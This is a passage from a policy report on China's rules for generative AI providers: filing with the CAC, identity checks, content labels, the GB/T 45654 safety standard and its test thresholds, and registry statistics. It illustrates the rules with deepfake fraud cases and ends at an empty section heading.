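# Provider registration, real-name rules and content labels as controls on generative AI misuse: China's record and its lessons

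## China's rules for generative AI providers and the misuse they target

China regulates generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, mainly through duties on the companies that offer it to the public. A company must verify its users' identities and label what its service produces as AI-made. If the service could sway public opinion, the company must also file it with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). China has no comprehensive AI law. The law firm DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* lists separate regulations and mandatory standards, and notes that the government's legislative plan for 2026 makes such a law a priority but gives no details or timetable.

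A fraud case from Shandong province illustrates the harm at issue. CCTV热线12's *AI换脸诈骗男网友13万元* (2026), a report from a programme of the state broadcaster, describes a man surnamed Li who believed for six years that he had a rich girlfriend online. She was in fact married with a child and short of money. In video chats, she used face-swapping software to appear with the face from a false identity card. Later she synthesised recordings of a "brother", who talked of 600,000 yuan in compensation for a demolished family factory. Li sent her more than 130,000 yuan (about $19,000) in half a year. He learned the truth when a debt collector for an online lender rang him.

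A state can try to prevent this at three points. Before the face-swapping service launches, officials can examine it and hold it back if its safeguards are poor. When the woman opens an account, the company can check her identity, so that police can trace the video to her and she knows they can. When she makes and sends the video, the company can mark it as synthetic, so that Li has a chance of noticing. China does all three, but marking is a poor fit for Li's case because platforms' labelling duty concerns published content, and she showed him the face in a private chat.

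All three controls also depend on a company within reach of Chinese law. 紫牛新闻's *留学生遭假警察监控13天索要758万 骗子AI换脸冒充反诈警察建警局场景* (November 2026) described a gang that posed as Shanghai police and prosecutors and kept a piano student in Berlin and his girlfriend on camera for 13 days. The gang used the names and faces of two real officers and demanded 7.58 million yuan as a bail deposit. The couple paid nothing, because the student slipped out early one morning and called the Chinese embassy. The calls with the gang ran over Teams, an American service. If the gang made the faces with a foreign tool, or with software on its own computers, no Chinese provider had a user to check or a video to label.

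### Who has to do what

The rules apply to five parties: providers, technical supporters, platforms, app stores and users. A provider offers a generative AI service to users. A technical supporter supplies the model or tool that another company's service runs on. A platform, such as Douyin, Weibo or Xiaohongshu (RedNote), distributes content that people made elsewhere. Most of their duties come from two Chinese central government documents, the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) and the *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025).

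| Party | Around launch | When a user opens an account | When someone makes or shares content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Assesses the service's security and files it, where the rules call for that | Verifies the user's identity | Reviews prompts and outputs, labels the output, keeps logs |
| Technical supporter | Files too; assesses tools that generate or edit faces and voices | | Reviews its algorithms periodically |
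| App store | Checks the app's filing, security assessment and labelling documents | | Suspends or removes apps that break the rules |
| Platform | | Verifies the identity of people who post | Looks for labels and other signs of AI, and adds a notice |
| User | | Gives a true identity | Declares AI content and leaves its labels in place |

China's rules place most of the responsibility on the provider. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) make the provider responsible, as the producer, for what its service generates, so a chatbot company is treated more like a publisher than a telephone company. If the provider finds illegal content, it must stop generating it, adjust the model and report to the authorities. If it finds a user breaking the law, it must warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep the records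 and report to the authorities.

Under China's deep synthesis provisions, companies whose tools edit faces or voices must prompt users to notify the person depicted and obtain that person's separate consent. The provisions do not require the companies to check that the person consented.

One company can hold two roles. DeepSeek, for example, supplies its model to other firms and runs its own chatbot (Qian, 2026, *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, Oxford China Policy Lab).

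The CAC, which has provincial and local offices, coordinates government supervision, while the telecommunications and police authorities supervise within their own fields. Qian finds a rough division of labour in practice. The CAC concentrates on companies, checking whether they have filed and label their content, and whether platforms catch unlabelled material. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, concentrates on people who use AI to make fake news. How the two bodies pass cases to each other remains unclear, and researchers at the ministry have complained of overlapping mandates. The balance may shift towards the police, as a draft cybercrime law, the *网络犯罪防治法（征求意见稿）* (2026), would put the ministry in the lead on preventing cybercrime.

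### The rules in order

Before China had a generative AI industry, its provisions on online audio and video, in force from January 2020, required prominent labels on inauthentic recordings made with deep learning. The main rules are listed below in chronological order.

- June 2017: the Cybersecurity Law takes effect. Article 26 of the current text, the National People's Congress' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025), obliges companies that offer publishing or messaging to require users' true identity, and to refuse service to anyone who withholds it. (In the original text this was Article 24.)
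- March 2022: the recommendation-algorithm provisions, available in English as DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), create the algorithm filing, which a company must submit within ten working days of starting its service. They also forbid platforms to go on spreading synthetic content that they have found unmarked until they have marked it.
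- January 2023: the deep synthesis provisions extend filing to technical supporters, require identity checks on users of synthesis tools, and introduce two sorts of label, one that people can perceive and one inside the file.
- August 2023: the generative AI Interim Measures, which the CAC issued with six other government bodies, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They leave out research and in-house use.
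- September 2025: the labelling measures take effect together with a mandatory technical standard. They set out where labels go and bring platforms, app stores and users into the labelling chain.

Each set of rules builds on earlier ones. The Interim Measures refer providers to the deep synthesis provisions for labelling and to the recommendation-algorithm provisions for filing. The labelling measures add detail to duties that companies had owed since January 2023. If a service from abroad does not comply with the rules, the Interim Measures allow the CAC to have other agencies use "technical measures" against it.

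China is still drafting new rules. DLA Piper reports that rules for AI companions and other humanlike services took effect in July 2026, and that a draft on digital avatars would require a clear label wherever an avatar appears.

### "Public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability"

This phrase determines who has to file. It appears, with small differences of translation, in the recommendation-algorithm provisions, the deep synthesis provisions and the Interim Measures. An early form appears in the CAC's 2017 rules on new technology in online news (*互联网新闻信息服务新技术新应用安全评估管理规定*), which predate all three. Under those rules, officials graded a new technology by its bearing on news and public opinion, its capacity for social mobilisation and the resulting content risks.

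A year later, the regulator and the police ministry applied the idea to internet services generally. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the Security Assessment of Internet-based Information Services* (2018) define the phrase to cover forums, blogs, microblogs, chat rooms, messaging groups, public accounts, short video, livestreaming, information sharing and mini programs (small apps that run inside a larger one). They also include any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or could mobilise people to carry out specific activities.

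The list does not include chatbots that answer one person at a time. However, the catch-all is broad enough to cover them, and the definition sets no minimum number of users, so regulators have considerable discretion over whether to include them.

The assessment for a qualifying service covers more than the technology. The company also has to examine how it verifies identities, keeps logs and stops illegal information from spreading, and what technical and data support it can give the police and state security. The launch assessment is therefore partly a check that the later controls are in place.

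The phrase is about influence over the public, which is a poor guide to the risk of fraud. A tool that clones a voice for a private phone call has almost no such influence but may do serious damage. The deep synthesis provisions address part of this problem. They require identity checks and labels whether or not the phrase applies. Article 15 also requires a security assessment for any tool that generates or edits faces or voices, although the company may carry out the assessment itself.

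### Two aims in one set of rules

The rules are meant both to protect people from harm and to control political speech, and the texts do not separate the two aims. Article 4 of the Interim Measures requires companies and users to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. The same article also protects individuals' likeness, reputation and privacy. A single sentence in the Cybersecurity Law covers acts ranging from overthrowing the socialist system to infringing another person's intellectual property.

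Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, traced the first two regulations from their final texts, back through state media and policy debates, to the events that prompted them. Both arose from the Communist Party's concern about online content, so controlling content was fairly clearly the first aim. The news app Toutiao chose stories by algorithm, which weakened the party's ability to set a single narrative, and a wave of face-swap videos alerted officials to deepfakes. Other concerns were added later, in response to outside pressure. A 2020 magazine article on how algorithms endangered food-delivery riders caused an outcry, and within a year the rules included protections for such workers. Companies also steered regulators away from the term "deepfakes" and towards the milder "deep synthesis".

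Zou and Zhang, two academics who studied the Interim Measures, also think the measures particularly target risks to "information content safety and security". Officials described a broader set of concerns in their published questions and answers, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, which first cite an instruction from Xi Jinping and then name false information, violations of personal information rights, data security and bias. When the labelling measures came out, the CAC cited false information and a disrupted online environment, according to Global Times' *China releases notice requiring AI-generated content be properly labelled*. The concerns about deepfakes and fraud in that article came from a legal scholar the newspaper interviewed.

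The two aims are hardest to separate in the category of "false information", which Chinese police usually call rumours. In the first half of 2026, police investigated more than 170 cases of people using AI tools to generate rumours and dealt with more than 190 people, according to Xinhua's *China intensifies fight against AI-enabled crimes* (2026). Such totals can include both an invented disaster that frightened a town and a post that only embarrassed an official.

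A single case can also involve different kinds of harm. Global Times' *Authorities release typical cases in crackdown on online rumors* (2026) describes an internet user in Guangxi, surnamed Huang, who made AI videos of interviews with people in police uniform to draw customers to a business. The police penalized Huang on grounds that included fabricating information, which many countries would treat as deceptive advertising, and damaging the credibility of the police, which is a different kind of harm.

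The distinction matters for judging results because the same rule can affect the two targets very differently. An office worker with a grievance may well stay silent once a platform has her name and number, but a fraud gang abroad that buys other people's identities has much less to fear. We can therefore learn little about fraud from evidence that identity checks make people careful about politics. For the same reason, "misuse" is best kept for fraud, impersonation, sexual deepfakes, fabricated news and the like, with a separate name for content the state bans on political grounds.

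### Compliance and effectiveness

Compliance is the degree to which people and companies do what a rule requires of them. Effectiveness is the degree to which the rule reduces the harm it targets, compared with what would have happened without it. Official statements often cite compliance as proof of effectiveness.

*新华调查丨揭秘“AI换脸”诈骗黑色产业链* (2026), an investigation by Xinhua's Chinese-language service, describes a police case from Jiaozhou, Shandong, in which a ring registered accounts on major platforms under stolen identities and sold more than 80,000 of them. The accounts passed the platforms' identity checks even though the registered names did not belong to the people using them. Buyers used the accounts to advertise foreign gambling and pornography sites. They preferred verified accounts because platforms give those wider posting rights, so the checks made the fraudulent accounts more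 valuable.

Labels have a similar weakness, because the people with the strongest reason to break the labelling rules are the ones the rules are meant to stop. The average compliance rate is therefore a poor guide to their behaviour. If users correctly declare 99 of every 100 AI videos they post, and the undeclared one is the fraud, compliance is 99 per cent but the rule has prevented no fraud. The labelling measures also let a provider supply a video without a visible label at the user's request, provided that the service agreement sets out the user's own duty to label and the provider keeps its logs for at least six months.

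Misuse could also fall for reasons unrelated to filing, identity checks or labels. *如何应对“AI换脸”“深度伪造”等新型技术犯罪？* (张, 2026) reports a senior police official's July 2026 account of the ministry's measures against AI crime. The measures were software that flags suspicious video calls and silent recorded ones, warnings passed to local police, and a function in the national anti-fraud app that tests video or voice clips for traces of AI. If AI fraud declined that year, labels would be only one of several possible explanations. The official also reported more than 600 inspections of AI services in six months and some 30 enforcement actions. Those figures measure the inspectors' work, not how much misuse occurs. A low number of penalties might mean that most companies comply or that inspectors rarely look closely.

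A rule may still work when compliance is patchy. Qian argues that compliance with the labelling rules is a spectrum, and that regulators mostly watch whether violations stay within a tolerable range. A labelling rule that half of all users ignore might still deter casual hoaxers. Testing this would require comparing outcomes with and without the rule. There are few chances to do so in China because each of these regulations took effect across the whole mainland on a single day, while the models kept improving.

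## How a service gets filed: documents, tests and the question of licensing

Filing involves three procedures with similar names, and one company may have to complete more than one of them.

Algorithm filing is the oldest of the three procedures and dates from 2022. A company uses forms in the CAC's online system to describe its algorithm and assess the risks. Model filing is stricter and covers generative AI services open to the public. Officials try out these services before launch. App registration applies to companies whose apps call a model that someone else has already filed.

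| | Algorithm filing | Model filing | App registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | An algorithm and the product that uses it | A generative AI service open to the public | An app or function that directly calls a filed model |
| Where it happens | The CAC's online system | The provincial CAC office, then the central CAC | The local CAC office |
| Official scrutiny | Largely a formality | Hands-on testing, sometimes in several rounds | Record-keeping, without substantive approval beforehand |
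| Result | Filing number | Filing number | Launch number |

The law does not set out model filing as a separate procedure. Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires only a security assessment and an algorithm filing, which a company may submit after launch. Officials added the testing in practice. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, is the best account of how it works. It draws on interviews, conducted between April and June 2024, with several Chinese lawyers who had taken AI companies through the process. The lawyers sometimes contradicted one another, and the procedures they described kept changing. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*, also found no explicit legal basis for the testing.

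### One chatbot's route to launch

A Beijing start-up that has trained its own model and wants to open a chatbot to the public would normally begin with algorithm filing. It uploads its business licence, identity documents for its legal representative and the person responsible for the algorithm, a letter of commitment, and the record that websites and apps need to operate in mainland China. It also completes a self-assessment, using the CAC's template for its type of algorithm. According to Pi and colleagues, the templates for recommendation systems focus on bias and manipulation, while those for generative AI focus on national security, misinformation and harmful output.

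Since the chatbot is public, the start-up also has to complete model filing. The lawyers disagreed on whether a company applies for this itself or waits for the CAC to ask. Either way, it prepares five more documents:

- a security self-assessment report;
- the service agreement that users will accept;
- the annotation rules, which are instructions for the people who label training data;
- the list of keywords that the service blocks;
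- the set of questions with which the company tested the model.

The start-up then creates accounts for the provincial CAC office so that testers can question the chatbot before the public can. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced the testing to other organisations, but could not name them. The questions are secret, though everyone interviewed expected content security to be the top priority. If the CAC dislikes the answers, the company retrains the model and the testers question it again. Sources differ on whether the provincial office runs its own tests or only forwards the papers to the central CAC.

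When the central CAC accepts the filing, the chatbot receives a filing number and is added to the published lists. Provincial offices announce new filings on a rolling basis, and the central CAC compiles them. Under its notice of November 2026, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, once the service is live the start-up must show the model's name and filing number in a prominent place or on the product's details page. An app that went through registration shows its launch number instead.

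In February 2026, Beijing officials said filing took two months on average, less than before the city began giving applicants one-to-one guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Beijing has filed more models than anywhere else in China, so offices with less practice may well be slower. Some companies may also wait much longer than the average, since the lawyers' accounts suggest that some go through many rounds of retraining.

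After launch, the start-up must report any change to its filed information within ten working days. If it closes the service, it has twenty working days to cancel the filing. The CAC also seems to stay in touch with providers informally, much as it does with social media platforms.

### What the 2025 standard requires

A company preparing its documents works mainly from a national standard, GB/T 45654, which took effect in November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The "T" marks the standard as recommended rather than compulsory, but the purpose stated in its introduction is to support filing, registration and testing, and Pi and colleagues describe it as the benchmark for model filing in practice. The drafters included a research institute of the police ministry, as well as Baidu, Alibaba Cloud,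 Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, companies that have to pass the test themselves. An earlier version, from February 2024, is translated in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024).

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. It then sets a minimum number of blocked keywords and test questions for each risk.

| Group | Risks | Keywords per risk | Test questions per risk |
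|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values (8) | Subverting state power; endangering national security, interests or image; separatism or undermining unity and stability; terrorism or extremism; ethnic hatred; violence, obscenity or pornography; false and harmful information; other content the law prohibits | 200 | 50 |
| Discrimination (9) | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health; other discrimination | 100 | 50 |
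| Commercial violations (5) | Infringing intellectual property; breaching business ethics; disclosing trade secrets; monopolistic or unfair competition; other violations | None set | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights (7) | Harming physical or mental health; using a person's likeness without permission; damaging reputation; damaging honour; invading privacy; infringing personal information rights; other violations | None set | 20 |
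| Failings in sensitive uses, such as medical or financial services (2) | Grossly inaccurate content; content too unreliable to help the user | None set | 20 |

The keyword library must contain at least 10,000 entries in total, and the company must update it every week. The test bank must contain at least 2,000 questions and be updated every month. The company draws at least 1,000 questions at random from this bank and has people judge the model's answers. It also has software judge the model's answers to at least 1,000 questions. In each check, at least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

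A separate test covers refusals. The company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, then tests the model on a sample of at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first sample and no more than 5 per cent of the second. The questions it should answer include ones on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a chatbot cannot pass by refusing to discuss China.

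A company also may not use a source of training data if more than 5 per cent of the source's content is illegal or "unhealthy". After filtering, people inspect at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable. Software then checks at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98 per cent of that sample must be acceptable.

Some requirements directly affect users who intend harm. A provider must screen what people type and suspend those who keep entering illegal material. It must also employ enough monitoring staff for the size of its service. The assessment includes a check that images and videos carry the labels that other rules require.

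To file, a small company has to write thousands of questions, keep them current, and pay people to read thousands of answers and training items, all before it has any customers. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline model filing and reduce companies' compliance costs. CSET questions whether China can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, given how fiercely its AI companies compete and how quickly they release new models.

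### What a 90 per cent pass mark lets through

Because the test uses a sample, a service slightly below the standard might pass by luck and one slightly above it might fail. A service passes if it gives at least 900 acceptable answers to 1,000 questions. If it answers each question acceptably with probability *p*, independently of the others, the number of acceptable answers follows a binomial distribution with mean 1,000*p* and standard deviation √(1,000*p*(1 − *p*)), which is about ten answers when *p* is near 0.9.

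| True rate of acceptable answers | Expected number in 1,000 | Chance of passing one check | Chance of passing two independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 880 | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| 90% | 900 | 53% | 28% |
| 92% | 920 | 99% | 98% |

The last column assumes that people and software would agree on every answer, which favours the software. Even so, the test distinguishes 88 per cent from 92 per cent very well. If the company draws its sample from a bank of only 2,000 questions, chance affects the result even less.

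Luck is therefore not the main weakness of the test. A bigger one is that the company writes the questions. Its score describes the model's behaviour on that question bank, and an inventive user may ask something quite different. (The score does not mean that one answer in ten would be harmful in ordinary use either, because the questions deliberately probe for trouble.)

The other weakness is that the 90 per cent applies to all the risks together. If a bank of 2,000 questions included 20 on the use of someone's likeness without permission, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them. A service that failed all of these but passed every other question would score about 99 per cent.

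A service could fail every question on the seven risks to other people's rights, which include privacy and reputation, and still pass. At the minimum of 20 questions each, these risks make up 140 of the 2,000 questions, or 7 per cent, so the service could still score about 93 per cent. The eight risks in the socialist values group need at least 50 questions each, or 400 in total, 20 per cent of the bank. A service that failed all of those would score about 80 per cent and almost certainly not pass.

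The keyword minimums and the refusal test also cover only the first two groups, so the standard is least demanding on the risks closest to deepfake abuse. Fraud has no entry of its own, although it could come under false information or other prohibited content. A scammer's script may also look harmless. The false "brother" in the Shandong romance fraud talked about compensation for a demolished factory, which a keyword filter would not be expected to block.

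Officials may notice such gaps when they test a service themselves, but as their questions are secret, nobody outside can tell.

### Registration or licensing?

Under a registration system, a company tells the state what it is doing, while under a licensing system it has to wait for permission. Bit Wise quotes two scholars who disagree about which system China has. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that, according to lawyers, many AI firms merely register their security assessments with local CAC offices and do not need a licence. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators treat the process more like licensing, because they withhold acceptance until they are satisfied that a model is safe.

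The legal texts support Zhang's reading. They call the procedure filing, refer back to a system designed for notification after launch, and do not mention a licence. One lawyer also pointed out that a company cannot really fail, because if the CAC is unhappy, the company adjusts its model and tries again.

Sheehan's view is based on what officials do, which is to get access to a service before the public does, ask for changes, and sometimes keep it offline for as long as they like. Pi and colleagues likewise classify the Chinese system as pre-market approval and note that launching without a number is illegal. Their evidence on this point is weaker than the interviews because they worked from public documents and could not observe how officials check what companies submit.

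In May 2024 the technology news site 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models, of which about 45 per cent had completed filing. That low share is not evidence of strict screening, because 60 of the 305 models came from academic institutions, which may never have planned a public service, and other developers may not have applied.

I think Sheehan is right about model filing, because a company that cannot launch until an official is satisfied needs permission, whatever the procedure is called.

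Zhang's description fits algorithm filing and, today, app registration. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from using one word for procedures that differ greatly in strictness.

Unlike an applicant for an ordinary licence, a company filing a model may never receive a formal refusal that it could challenge, and may just wait or give up.

The CAC also has a practical reason to apply the strict procedure to fewer services. A lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the agency was struggling with the number of filings and was considering sorting them by risk. App registration does some of that sorting. By the end of October 2026, 955 apps and functions had completed it, compared with 1,245 services that had completed model filing.

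### Cases at the edge

The definitions are clear enough for a company that trains a model and builds a chatbot on it, but other arrangements are harder to classify.

A travel app that sends its users' questions to a model Baidu has filed qualifies for app registration, so the travel company needs only to register locally and display the details. If the company retrains the model on its own data, it would, on a natural reading of the CAC's notice, need a model filing of its own. The notice reserves registration for apps that "directly" call a filed model, and a retrained model may behave quite differently from the one that officials tested. An app that calls a foreign model nobody has filed in China cannot use app registration either.

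It is less clear whether a tool sold only to businesses must be filed. In-house use is exempt, so a bank that builds an assistant for its own staff should not have to file. But a company that supplies such tools may still have to make an algorithm filing as a technical supporter. Baidu made two for its ERNIE model, one for its consumer products and one for what it sells to businesses. Industry insiders also told Bit Wise that officials interpret "public" broadly and have sometimes asked for model filing of products meant only for business customers. Subsidies can also push companies to file. A Beijing development zone subsidises privately installed models only if the CAC has them on file, according to 北京经济技术开发区's *2026年上半年人工智能“模型券”办事指南*.

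The rules leave a larger gap when a provider makes a major update, such as replacing the model behind its chatbot with a far more capable one under the same name. The standard requires the provider to repeat its own safety assessment after an "important" update, but it does not define "important" or require officials to test the new version. Providers must report changes to the information they filed, but that information need not include every new version of a model. In September and October 2026, the CAC recorded a change to only one filed service. Providers almost certainly updated many more models than that in those two months, so a filing number is poor evidence that anyone in government has examined the version now running.

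Downloadable weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, fit the system least well. The rules regulate services, and the standard defines a provider as someone who offers a service through an interactive or programmable interface. Posting weights for download does not clearly meet that definition. A company that builds a public chatbot on the weights has a service to file, but if a fraudster runs them on a home computer, there is no service or provider for the CAC to test.

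China has made more progress with models that run on phones. In September 2026, the CAC announced the filing of three such services (第一财经, *网信中国：3款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案*, 2026). Under the standard, the user must activate an on-device model through an official channel. The device must screen the model's output for keywords, keep safety logs and receive updates whenever it goes online. These safeguards depend on a manufacturer that controls the software and remains in contact with the phone, so someone who downloads only the model's weights can leave them all out.

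### App stores as gatekeepers

App stores do much to enforce filing in practice, because a company that ignores the CAC may still need a store to reach its users. The law firm Han Kun's *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023) describes how a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps with ChatGPT-related services on 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect. The store told developers that their apps lacked the permits needed to operate in China, and referred them to the deep synthesis provisions.

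Pi and colleagues report that some app stores now ask for an algorithm filing number before they list a new app. This takes the state little effort, because a handful of stores can screen thousands of developers. A store can confirm that a number exists and belongs to the right company, but this does not show how the app behaves or whether its model has changed since filing. Services that people open in a web browser do not go through a store.

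### The 2026 rules on AI companions

The newest assessment applies to services that offer continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character and way of communicating. Han Kun (2026) gives AI companions, virtual partners and AI psychological counselling as typical examples. Customer service bots, work assistants and educational tools fall outside the rules if they do not involve that kind of interaction.

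A provider must assess its service and send a report to the provincial CAC office when it launches the service or adds companion features to an existing one. It must do so again if new technology significantly changes the service, if a risk to national security or the public interest appears, or if the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) stresses that these duties add to the existing ones. A large companion app may therefore need an algorithm filing, a model filing and this assessment. The CAC's notices first listed a companion service under a separate category in the September and October 2026 batch.

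Earlier batches may have included similar services under the general heading.

The older filing rules have no such user thresholds. The assessment also differs, since GB/T 45654 concentrates on what a model produces, while a companion provider must also report how many people use the service, for how long and at what ages. The provider must explain how it protects children and older people, handles complaints, and recognises and responds to a user in crisis.

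Provincial offices review these reports on paper every year. If a provider has not carried out a proper assessment, the offices can order a new one and inspect the company in person. The CAC also checks companion providers' algorithm filings every year under Article 26 of the rules (*人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, 2026). App stores must confirm that a companion app has completed its assessment and filing, and must refuse, suspend or remove one that breaks the rules.

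One duty comes close to fraud prevention. If a provider finds that a user is suffering or about to suffer a serious financial loss, it must offer help and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. This might help a man who tells his AI companion that an online girlfriend keeps asking him for money, if the system recognises the scam. The duty would not apply to an ordinary video call in which the girlfriend asked him for money.

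## What the public registry records show and leave out

The CAC publishes lists of completed filings and registrations, but not of applications that companies abandoned or that officials are still considering. The lists are still the obvious place to look for evidence that companies obey the filing rules, and researchers have also used them to measure China's AI industry.

### One entry, field by field

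Cainiao, the logistics arm of the e-commerce group Alibaba, completed a model filing in early 2024. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, a study of the registry as of April 2025, gives the filing number as ZheJiang-CaiNiaoWuLiuDaMoXing-20240116. Most of that number repeats the rest of the entry: the province, the model's name in romanised Chinese ("Cainiao logistics large model") and what looks like the date. The table compares the entry with Pi and colleagues' list of the material companies must submit.

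| Subject | Cainiao's public entry | What the regulator also receives |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Name | Business licence, identity documents, proof that the person responsible for the algorithm works there |
| Model | Name | Data sources, architecture, how the algorithm works, annotation rules |
| Use | Nothing | How users reach each function, monthly active users, protections for children |
| Safety | Nothing | Self-assessment, blocked keywords, test questions |
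| Official decision | Province, number, date | Any record of the officials' own tests |

Entries for algorithm filings are slightly fuller because they include the product and its main purpose. One from DingTalk, Alibaba's workplace app, covers an algorithm that turns video call audio into meeting minutes. The company writes this public description itself. Guangzhou's official filing guide lists four main documents for an algorithm filing, only one of which contains text for publication.

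Someone who looks up a face-swapping app in the public registry can learn only that it exists, who runs it and roughly what it is for. The self-assessment may tell the regulator whether the app asks for consent from the person whose face it uses, but the public can't get this information from the registry.

The CAC releases the lists in batches as Word files, with no search page, so researchers who want to check them have to download and combine the files by hand.

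### Growth since 2023

The CAC keeps running totals of model filings and app registrations. The table leaves out algorithm filings, which are a separate and much larger series.

| End of | Model filings | App registrations |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| June 2025 | 439 | 233 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
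| June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The 2023 figure comes from a CAC report that Cui (2025) covered for China Daily. The 2024 figure comes from a CAC statement that MLex summarised in *China's generative AI services see surge in filings, registration in 2024* (2025).

New filings rose from 137 in the first half of 2025 to 309 in the second, judging by the mid-year count in MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025) and the year-end count in MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). In *China’s AI Landscape*, Qian notes a surge in newly developed models about six months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. She thinks the timing fits reports of developers rushing to compete with R1, since a model has to be finished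 before review starts and the review takes two to five months.

New filings slowed at the start of 2026 and then recovered. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) recorded 48 in January and February, and Digital Policy Alert recorded 72 in March and April. Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reported 120 in May and June, and its *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reported 124 in July and August. The CAC's notice of November 2026 added 133 for September and October.

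App registrations grew even faster, from 46 in the first two months of the year to 224 in September and October. More companies may have been building on other firms' models, or local offices may have been pressing harder for registration, but the totals don't show which.

Since the end of 2023, each total for model filings has equalled the previous total plus the new filings, although providers are supposed to cancel their filings when they close a service. In such a crowded market, some filed services have very likely closed in nearly three years. The 1,245 total is therefore best read as the number of filings ever completed, and the number of filed services still running is probably lower.

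Some filings do not represent new models. The Beijing government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025) announced that Mercedes-Benz had filed a "large model", which is a voice assistant for its cars that uses Skylark, a model from Douyin. Some filings now cover functions built into phones. Yicai's *网信办发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息* (2026) includes Apple Intelligence among seven such services.

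### Three datasets, three totals

Three groups of researchers have compiled the CAC's lists into datasets, and their totals look hard to reconcile.

| | Trivium China | Qian | Pi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records up to | April 2025 | November 2025 | November 2025 |
| Total | 3,739 | Over 6,000 | 5,822 |
| Algorithm filings for generative tools | Yes (3,234) | Yes | Yes (about 5,080) |
| Algorithm filings for recommendation and similar systems | No | No | Yes (about 740) |
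| Model filings and app registrations | Yes (505) | Yes | Apparently not |
| Who counts as one company | The corporate group | The corporate group, for large developers | Each registered entity |

The differences come mostly from dates and scope. Trivium's count stops seven months before the others, when, by its estimate, the CAC was approving 250 to 300 generative tools a month. Pi and colleagues include algorithms that recommend or rank content, which the other two leave out. About 5,080 of their 5,822 entries, or 87 per cent, concern generative AI. Adding the model filings and app registrations completed by late 2025, somewhat under 1,200 in all, gives a little over 6,000, as in Qian's dataset.

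Trivium's count of 505 "generative AI" records needs a similar correction, because it almost certainly combines model filings with app registrations. The CAC had only 439 model filings at the end of June 2025, so there cannot have been 505 in April. According to MLex's summary, 93 of the 439 were new, which leaves 346 before that batch. Adding 159 app registrations would give exactly 505, and 159 falls between the CAC's app registration counts for December 2024 and June 2025.

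Company rankings also depend on how researchers count subsidiaries. Trivium puts Alibaba first with 66 entries, ahead of Tencent with 52. Pi and colleagues put Tencent first with 33, followed by ByteDance, Baidu, SenseTime and Xiaobing (a former Microsoft research team), and Alibaba is not in their top five. Alibaba files through many subsidiaries, including Cainiao, DingTalk, the shopping site Tmall and the food delivery service Ele.me. Trivium combines their entries, while Pi and colleagues count each subsidiary separately.

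A company's rank also depends on which list is used. China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, has 41 entries in Trivium's data but only three models in Qian's analysis, because Trivium also counts algorithm filings for tools such as ringtone generators. DeepSeek has only two or three entries in any ranking. A high rank mainly reflects how many products and subsidiaries a company has.

Counting by entity also affects Pi and colleagues' finding that 76 per cent of the 3,787 entities in their data have a single entry, which they take to mean that most participants are small. Many surely are, but a large company's subsidiary that has only one product also has a single entry. Trivium found 2,353 company names in its data and guessed that they belonged to about 2,000 separate companies.

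None of the datasets is perfectly clean. Trivium used DeepSeek's model to sort the tools by sector, checked a sample of 500, and warns of small errors and some duplicates. Its figures for three state telephone companies add up to 85, but it gives their total as 75. Qian's dataset builds partly on Trivium's, and all three rely on the CAC's lists, so their agreement shows that the researchers copied the lists accurately, but not how complete the lists are.

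The data still show what kinds of tools companies offer. Trivium placed 1,114 tools, about 30 per cent, in a category of audio and visual software that includes face-swapping, speech generation and voice changing. Deepfake fraud uses these kinds of tools, so the registry at least gives officials a list of companies to inspect.

### What never reaches the lists

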